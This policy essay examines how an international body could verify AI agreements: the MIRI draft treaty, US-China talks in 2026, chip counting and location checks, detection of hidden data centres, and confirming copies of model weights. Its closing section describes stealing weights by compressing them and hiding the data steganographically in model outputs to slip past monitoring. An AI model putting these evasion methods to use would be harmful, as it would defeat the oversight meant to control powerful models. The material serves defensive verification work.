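A government that joined the MIRI treaty would give foreign officials a say in what its companies build. A Chinese inspector in Texas could stop an American training run by withholding a signature, and an American inspector could do the same in China. Neither country's voters could remove the other's inspector. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejects even the first steps in this direction. He wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a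 super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Smaller countries would have more to complain about, because the United States and China would write the rules and Scher and colleagues propose using sanctions, if necessary, to bring in reluctant states. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, poses a special difficulty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does at its nuclear facilities.

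Supporters can answer that the two leading powers keep a veto and that any state may leave with 12 months' notice. However, the right to leave is limited, because the other members could use those months to make sure that the departing state had no means of building superintelligence. A body that only counted chips and reported transfers would require much less of its members. They would have to admit foreign inspectors to some buildings, but the inspectors could not forbid anything. The United States already expects other countries to accept visits by BIS agents to data centres in Southeast Asia, so it can hardly object to such visits on principle.

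The powers would be harder to keep modest if the aim were a lasting cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one chip within three years to stay as strict. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods and to interview researchers. Critics who suspect that chip counting would lead to wider surveillance can point to this part of the plan. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think it would be worse to let a race put superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

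### False alarms

The draft treaty would let members respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks. A mistaken finding could therefore start a war. Mistakes are likely, because a hash can fail to match after a cosmic ray flips one bit in a computer's memory. *A system overview* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if its members treated every fault as cheating, and cites the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons. But if members excused every mismatch as a fault, a cheat could easily pass off violations as faults.

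The proposed remedy is to agree in advance on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a clear verdict of error or malice. The MIRI draft gives a state five days to answer an inquiry and has the Council review any use of force. These procedures would help with an isolated fault, but they are less reassuring if the evidence is ambiguous and one member believes it has only weeks to act. An occasional wrong finding by a monitor would be tolerable if its findings had no automatic military consequences.

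### Trade and military secrets

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building and requires a log of who has looked at what. But these rules can't stop an inspector who has read a developer's training code from remembering a valuable method.

The problem is worst at military facilities. If a treaty exempts them, a government can move forbidden training there, but if the treaty covers them, a rival's inspectors enter some of the country's most secret buildings.

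*A system overview* has a better answer to the problem of secrecy than the MIRI draft. It assumes that the inspecting state wants to steal weights, code and training data. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form, and machines would do most of the reading. The inspected state could insist on inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another. But the system is still only a design, and its author invites specialists to find mistakes in it. The UN Board notes that the newest chips can already run a test without showing either party the other's secrets, though probably not securely enough to stop every state.

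A monitor of transfers would need access to fewer secrets than a monitor of training, because it could count the chips in a building without reading any code. Armed forces might still refuse to let a rival know which buildings hold their chips.

### Rules that slow the leader

The US government thinks it is ahead in AI and wants to stay there. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American frontier laboratories are the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a cap that applied equally to the United States and China would weaken that defence.

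Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty. They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that a race makes extinction more likely. This argument depends on the size of the risk, because someone who thinks it is tiny has little reason to accept a cap, however well a neutral body could check it. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower chance.

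That person might still accept monitoring without a cap. Inspectors who count chips don't slow anyone's research, although a rival would learn from the totals how much it had to build to catch up.

### Control by the member states

Kratsios worries about an international body that its members can't control, but members could also have so much control that the body would be useless. Under the MIRI draft, a country could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. Read literally, the draft lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own facilities.

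The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries keep gathering their own intelligence. If China vetoed a visit to a site that American satellites had photographed, the United States could still judge the site from the photographs. A country without satellites would learn only that someone had refused the visit. The two powers might also agree to overlook each other's breaches. Adding members to the Council would make such a bargain harder to keep, but each would bring another veto.

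### Whether national controls are enough

Scher and Thiergart concede the practical case against a treaty. If export controls and security around weights hold, the United States could regulate frontier AI through domestic law without fearing that someone else would build it first, at least in the short term. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips and that the United States was cutting off remote access. BIS can also act faster than treaty negotiators, and its November rule took effect within days.

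But the charges over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled semiconductors suggest that export controls have leaked. A lead in chips also doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models. The six-month estimate by Scher and colleagues implies that the lead in models was much smaller than the lead in chips. Bessent himself attributes China's weak demand for H200s to its effort to build its own chip industry. If that effort succeeds, BIS will have no American supplier to ask for records and no future shipments to withhold. National controls therefore look like a good substitute for a treaty for some years, but a worse one as China makes more of its own chips.

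Export controls could also make an international monitor easier to establish. Scher and Thiergart observe that the controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part in monitoring. The MIRI Technical Governance Team makes a similar argument in response to the objection that countries outside a treaty would race ahead. It argues that a coalition with the advanced chips, the factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter them. That coalition would need China's chip factories as well as TSMC's.

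### The US-China talks of 2026

MIRI expects that governments would adopt its treaty in stages. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start to track their own chips. Next, they set up secure channels between officials and tell each other in advance about major training runs. Finally, they test ways of verifying limits and negotiate a binding agreement. The two governments have so far made a few promises and agreed to open a channel.

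The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China objected to American restrictions and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. China had not taken that position before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The White House announced the agreement in a statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported.

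Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

**September dialogue and incident channel.** On the day of his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi called for AI to stay under human control in his remarks at the White House. Earlier that week, Bessent had said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

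The two governments then published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

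Neither published text gives either side a right to verify what the other tells it. The channel is for notifying the other side of incidents, so a Chinese company that moved 1,000 chips or copied its weights abroad would presumably have nothing to report unless something went wrong.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. VOA found that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, which makes it weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) repeats, Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military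 AI*. An inspector would find compliance hard to monitor anyway, because counting chips can't show who gave an order.

Trump's position is unclear. At the Shenzhen summit he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. The two statements are compatible if he means that each country should regulate its own companies after talking to the other, an arrangement that would exclude a neutral monitor.

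In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren advise the two governments to keep their talks regular and narrow. They point to a long-standing arrangement on military safety at sea as proof that the two can sustain such a dialogue. Their advice may keep the AI talks going, but a right to enter data centres is too broad a subject for narrow talks. China did not offer to admit inspectors in its 2024 statement or in its accounts of the 2026 talks, although its support for a central UN role makes it sound more open than Washington to an international body.

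## Can a monitor detect undeclared chips and computing power?

A right to enter data centres is useful only if the monitor knows where to go and what should be there. With existing methods, a monitor can check a declared stock of chips fairly cheaply and would probably notice if many were missing. Finding an undeclared data centre is much harder. Satellite images reveal most sites with 10,000 or more H100s, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings.

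### Production and sales records

A monitor first needs to know how many chips exist. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of who owns each AI chip. Monitors would count chips at the factory, follow them through cutting and packaging, and record each chip's unique number and final buyer. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would later report resales and breakages.

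The counting could be cheap because so few companies are involved. In 2023, Shavit found fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips at the scale AI training needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three companies make the fast memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

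With a complete directory, a monitor could subtract the declared and scrapped chips from the number produced, and the remainder would be unaccounted for. Public records already allow a rough version of this calculation. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million. That figure limits how much capacity could be hidden, but it doesn't show where the chips are or whether one party controls them.

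A monitor may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked just for large sites.

Sales records are weakest when they all come from one company. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the sales to Megaspeed that Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. Bloomberg also found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company. If both the records and Nvidia's statement are accurate, someone else supplied the processors. A monitor with only Nvidia's files would have missed these imports, but adding the customs data would have let it ask who the seller was.

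A registry started now would miss chips that companies have already sold unless their owners declared them. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of these chips were already in use and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. The number of unregistered chips grows every year that governments delay.

### Counting a sample

Inspectors can check a declared stock without looking at every chip. They choose serial numbers at random from the owner's list and ask to see those chips. The number on each chip shows that the owner hasn't secretly resold it.

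If a fraction *m* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, each random check has a 95% chance of finding its chip in place. The chance that 59 checks all find their chip in place is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so a monitor that makes 59 checks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. For the same chance, the monitor needs about 299 checks if 1% of the chips are missing and about 2,995 if 0.1% are missing.

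The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the stock. A data centre with a million chips needs no more checks than one with 100,000, and a small one needs slightly fewer. For 1,000 chips with 10 missing, 258 checks are enough. However, 1% of the stock in a data centre with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, more than the 758 needed to reach the threshold of the US remote-access rule.

The calculation is valid only if the monitor chooses the serial numbers and the operator can't predict them. Inspectors also need to visit an owner's sites at about the same time to avoid counting a chip twice. If a chip is missing, the monitor can ask about that specific chip, but that doesn't prove smuggling, since chips break and clerks make mistakes.

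Shavit estimates that an inspector who read each chip's serial number and examined its activity logs could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, one person could do 299 checks in less than four months, and reading serial numbers alone would be much quicker. Owners who don't want inspectors in the building could send the selected servers to a neutral site.

Travel and staff make inspections expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends reserving them for high-risk exports. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar thinks even that would not be enough. An inspector could instead direct a video tour remotely, which costs less, but an operator could stage the tour or generate the footage with AI.

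Random checks of declared chips cannot find an undeclared site, however many the monitor makes. An operator might declare 10,000 chips in Malaysia and keep another 2,000 in an undeclared warehouse. The monitor picks serial numbers only from the declared 10,000, so all the checks could succeed. Only production, sales or customs records could show that the operator had obtained 12,000.

### Location by signal delay

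A chip can help to show where it is by answering a message from a server whose location the monitor knows. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. We divide by two because the signal travels there and back. Light covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is about 1,000 km. A cautious monitor would use the larger figure unless it knew that the whole connection ran through fibre.

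If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a 10-millisecond answer rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, but can't distinguish a data centre in Malaysia from one in Singapore. With a server in Hanoi, the same answer wouldn't rule out Guangzhou, about 800 km away. The monitor would need a faster answer or several servers whose ranges overlap in a smaller area. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* puts the usual precision at tens to hundreds of miles.

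Indirect network routes and busy equipment delay a chip's response, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. If a chip next door to the server takes 40 milliseconds to respond, the test shows only that it is somewhere within 6,000 km. A slow response is therefore weak evidence that a chip has moved. The test gives strong evidence that something is nearby when the response is fast, but the monitor still has to know that the right chip sent it.

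In a location check, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart identify this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Burga thinks it would be very difficult to fake locations at scale. He admits that an owner can easily take a chip offline, but says its failure to respond would alert BIS.

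The method costs little and gives frequent results. It uses functions that advanced chips already have, and it needn't reveal what the chips are doing. But Avellar notes that it shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone switches them on. This is a serious gap because diversion can happen before a chip reaches its declared data centre.

Like sampling, measuring signal delay doesn't find undeclared sites. The monitor can measure only chips that respond to its servers, and the owner of a secret data centre has no reason to connect its chips to them. If the chips were once registered, their failure to respond may prompt an investigation, but it won't show where they are.

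**Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence** already works partly in this way. A small program on each server sends information about the chips to a service that Nvidia runs, and customers can view their chips by location. The tool estimates location from this information and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

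On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies abroad must use its Fleet Intelligence tool and promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this number doesn't measure how well the tool catches diversion. The tool works with the H100 and H200 generation, but can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only for the two later generations. Nvidia hasn't given a timetable or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's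 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply.

Like an on-site count, a location check doesn't show who is using a chip. To find that out, the monitor would need customer records or a way to check what the chips compute.

### Power, cooling and network traffic

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to get rid of it. A monitor can look for these signs at sites that aren't on any list. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the signs weaken as a site gets smaller.

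| Chips, in H100 equivalents | Constant power draw | Typical cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning beside a 12-metre container | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

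A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small, so a row of them next to one is suspicious. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

In a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, a program that searched satellite images for data centres recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four smaller sites, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base their figure of 10,000 chips on this one study. They accept that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

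A monitor can use satellites without the host country's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace, and both show only the outside of a building.

A monitor needs the power company's cooperation to get electricity records, and a data centre that generates its own power may not appear in them. The records help most when combined with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use far more electricity than its apparent purpose requires. But high electricity use alone doesn't identify AI work, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot. The US government has counted 137 of them, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

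A monitor outside a data centre can learn less from network traffic. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but that traffic stays inside the data centre. Traffic through the outside connection is modest and irregular. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be close to the building, so a monitor can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

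Inside a declared site, the same measurements can help show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reliably distinguish forbidden training from permitted work if a government were trying to deceive the monitor. They see more promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires sending little data over that link, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run spread over many groups. A monitor would have to inspect the cabling but wouldn't need to see any code.

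### Checking what the chips compute

The idea of checking AI training by sampling chips goes back largely to Shavit's paper. He wanted governments to be able to tell whether anyone had carried out a forbidden training run, without making developers hand over their data or models. His scheme has three parts:

- At random moments, built-in software briefly pauses each chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It saves a hash of this snapshot where an inspector can find it later.
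- The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
- Governments monitor the supply of chips and maintain the directory of owners, so that inspectors know which chips to sample.

An inspector takes the hash from a sampled chip and asks the developer for the matching training record. To check that the record is genuine, the two sides repeat short stretches of the training on separate, offline computers that both trust. If the results are close to the saved weights, the inspector can check the record for violations, such as a training run above an agreed size. The data and weights never leave the trusted computers.

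The number of checks needed follows from the same reasoning as for missing chips. Shavit estimates that a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations spread over a year would use 314 H100s. If the owner has 100,000, a random check has a 0.314% chance of picking one of those 314. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of saving at least one in 30 days. A single check therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence. Shavit calculates that 771 checks over the year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

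Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would take only 60 checks a year on the same owner, but catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300.

Shavit assumed a world total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would then have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With 20.2 million chips and the same assumptions, it would take about 470 inspectors. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would reduce that to about 47. Staffing looks manageable at either threshold, provided the technology works.

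Several parts of Shavit's scheme didn't exist in 2023. Shavit knew of no provably secure way to verify a training record, and researchers had defeated earlier methods for a simpler version of the problem. The built-in software also couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, so the scheme would have to exempt some of the owner's chips. Many older chips lacked the security features it needed. Developers would also have to store intermediate versions of the weights, each of which can take up terabytes, and pay for the repeated training. Shavit thought they would accept a 1% increase in computing costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

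*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting evidence from the network cables instead of the chips, so the method would work with existing chips and wouldn't depend on their security features. It would also keep evidence of every calculation by a model, whereas Shavit's snapshots show only what was in a chip's memory at a few random moments. This matters for rules about how people use a finished model, because a forbidden use may last only seconds and snapshots could miss it.

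The new design relies on the same logic of deterrence. A government that wants to appear honest will hesitate to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds its expected gain. The monitor can deter cheating without examining every record. But the design doesn't specify how small a secret project would have to be before it stopped mattering.

Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip and an enclosure destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. All these systems check only the machines they are installed on, so they would not detect a secret data centre.

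### What is feasible now

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for checking international AI agreements. They divide the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, preventing forbidden use at monitored sites and finding hidden computing capacity. They judge the first two technically feasible and expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI falls. The proposals focus more on monitored sites than on finding hidden ones.

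Scher and Thiergart's optimism about known chips depends partly on drastic last resorts. If nobody can tell what a monitored data centre is computing, the monitor can have the data centre's power cut off. If governments lose track of new chips, they can halt production. Both measures would work, but few governments would agree to them merely to resolve a doubt. A monitor that has to let ordinary business continue needs reliable workload checks, and Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research. For now, chip tracking and on-site counts are much closer to practical use than workload checks.

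Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a monitor could find most undeclared sites with 10,000 or more H100 equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. If someone did, they can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

At their theoretical peak, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned US control on weights, in about 59 days. Their combined total processing performance is about 158 million, 13 times the limit in the remote-access rule. A site just above the remote-access limit would draw less than one megawatt and look from the air like many other commercial buildings.

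Large training runs may also become easier to divide among sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together. A monitor that watched only the biggest data centres would miss such a project, so even fairly small sites might need monitoring.

Tracking new chips would make the search for hidden sites easier over time. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the monitor would need to find only chips that companies had sold before tracking began. Whistleblowers, building permits and interviews could help find those. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study the legal and commercial obstacles, which may stop a monitor before technical limits do. They also did not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

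### The dispute over location tracking

The US chip industry questions whether even tracking known chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

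Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has publicly confirmed the conversation. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that they agreed with him that the technology was readily available. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, says that Nvidia has called software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s.

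Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that owners could easily fake the results, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of a Semafor report. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes much of the company's opposition to a fear of losing foreign customers' trust. That is a serious commercial concern, but it isn't evidence that tracking can't work.

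Part of the disagreement comes from treating different tasks as one. Nvidia's November announcement makes it hard to deny that a manufacturer can locate a cooperating customer's chips, but it doesn't show that the tool would catch an owner determined to deceive it. The industry can therefore still fairly say that tracking is untested against smugglers.

A company could meet the bill's requirements through signals, site inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Sworn statements are weak evidence, though, and inspections are expensive. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found in September that signals were the cheapest of the three.

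### A field trial

Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Fund objects that nobody can validate a system at that scale without first deploying it. A trial with a few thousand chips could resolve most of this disagreement.

A test of the tracking system should use both H200s and newer chips, located in several countries, some close to China. Independent testers would secretly move some chips to other agreed sites and leave the rest in place. The system's operators would not know which chips had moved. They would have to report each move, and the testers would record how long they took.

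If the system caught all of 59 separate moves in the trial, the testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of moves like these. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1%, they would need it to catch 299 in a row. Moving 59 chips together in one crate would count as only one test, since the system would probably catch or miss them all together.

False alarms matter just as much, because if 1% of honestly placed chips set off an alarm each month, a network of 100,000 would produce 1,000 cases a month, far more than BIS could visit. The testers should therefore put some chips through ordinary repairs, power cuts and network faults during the trial. They should also follow other chips from the factory to the data centre and measure how long those chips are invisible to the monitor on the way.

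The hardest part would be a supervised attack, in which skilled security teams, working in a closed setting with the owners' permission, would try to make chips report a false location. They would publish how much time and money this took per chip but keep the methods secret. If deceiving the system cost more per chip than smugglers could earn, the industry's claim would be much weaker. If one cheap method worked on thousands of chips, Nvidia's warning to congressional staff would be right, and monitors would have to rely more on inspections.

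For a different test, of whether monitors can find undeclared sites, a government could choose real data centres of various sizes and ordinary buildings that resemble them, then ask search teams to tell them apart using satellite images and power records. That would show whether detection becomes unreliable near 10 megawatts, a conclusion that now depends on a sample with only four sites below that size.

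## Can a monitor detect an undeclared copy of model weights?

A monitor can't count on detecting an undeclared copy of model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector has no gap to notice, as there would be if a chip were stolen from a rack. The monitor has to catch the copying as it happens or find the copy later. It can do much more to confirm the copies that a developer declares.

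### Size and copying time

The defender's main advantage is that the weights of a frontier model fill a very large file. The shortest time in which anyone can copy them over a network is

t = N × b / r

where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits that store each one, and r is the speed of the connection in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each comes to 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A 10-gigabit connection carries that in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A monitor that reviews network records once a week would probably learn of the first copy days too late, but it would have 13 chances to notice the second.

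A thief may not need to send the whole terabyte. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. They then trained it on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 0.01% of the original training data, to recover lost accuracy. The resulting model scored 54.9% on a test of general knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would shrink to about 144 gigabytes and take 13 days to send at 1 megabit per second.

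Nobody has shown that this compression works on a frontier model. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion weights and gave it less repair training, its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. They suspect that larger models compress better, but for a model with 70 billion weights they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. A cautious monitor should still plan for a file several times smaller than the original.

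### Limits on outgoing traffic

An operator can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the building. At a cap of about 0.25 megabits per second, 1 terabyte would take a year to leave. That limit may be workable at a site that only stores or trains a model, but a site that serves the public needs far more. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. A hundred million such users receive 3 terabytes a day, an average of 278 megabits per second. At that speed, over 1,000 times the one-year cap, a thief could take 1 terabyte of weights in eight hours.

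Dividing the users among many sites slows down a thief who has access to only one of them. A site with 1% of the users needs 2.8 megabits per second, and sending a terabyte at that rate takes 33 days. But a thief with access to many sites could take a different part of the file from each, so the monitor has to add up the traffic from every place that holds the model.

A thief who replaced everyone's answers with pieces of the weights would soon be discovered. Brown and colleagues therefore imagine one who controls up to 200,000 of the 100 million accounts and hides data in the answers to those accounts, using up to a tenth of the bits. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, pictures or sound is called steganography. With their highest values, stealing the trillion-weight model would take this long:

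| What each user receives per day | Full file, 1 terabyte | Compressed file, 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 4.6 years | 8 months |
| Text and one image | 33 days | 5 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 40 hours | 6 hours |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the operator has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. A thief limited to text would then get the full file out undetected about 19% of the time, and the compressed file about 79% of the time. The daily chance is a guess, but the comparison shows that basing a limit on the full file could understate the risk. The risk is much higher if the servers also send out pictures and speech. An operator can reduce it by producing pictures and speech on separate machines, so that the servers with the language model's weights send out only text.

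The operator can also compress the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) cut answers to about 3% of their original size by having a model shorten them and then encoding the result. For the 100 million text users, that would reduce the traffic to about 8 megabits per second, still 33 times the one-year cap. In a more extreme version, a small model outside the protected area sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to improve its own answer. On several tests, though, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions. Customers who pay for the large model may not accept either method.

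Traffic limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of a data centre. They also do little to stop a developer from making an undeclared copy itself, because developers have good reasons to send whole models between their own data centres over fast private links. The monitor would have to match each large transfer on those links to a declaration.

### Confirming a declared copy

Suppose a developer in Texas declares that it has sent a model to a data centre in Singapore. The monitor can compare each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If the hashes match, the files are identical.

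The data centre in Singapore could repeat the hash it got from Texas, so the monitor should give both sites the same new random number to hash together with the file. Only someone with access to the whole file can produce the right hash. The monitor never has to hold the weights, which avoids one of the security risks that Hurel and colleagues list. An inspector should watch the calculation in Singapore, since the data centre could otherwise pass the number to a third site. Even then, a match doesn't show that the service in Singapore runs on that file.

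Hashes are little help in finding stolen copies, because the hash no longer matches if a thief compresses the model, trains it a little more or stores its weights at 4 bits instead of 8. Brown and colleagues propose a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made the copy. They added a 128-bit record in a tenth of a second and could still read all of it after further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. If each authorised copy had its own watermark, a monitor that obtained a stolen file could tell which copy it came from. However, each copy would then also have its own hash, and the monitor couldn't examine a stolen file that the thief kept private.

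A register of authorised copies would list the hash of each file, its location, who is responsible for it, and when the developer made and deleted it. The monitor would have to decide what counts as a copy. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the trillion-weight model. A site with 100,000 H200s could have up to 12,500 copies running at once, and the number would change with demand. Registering the stored files and the buildings where the model may run makes more sense than registering each running copy.

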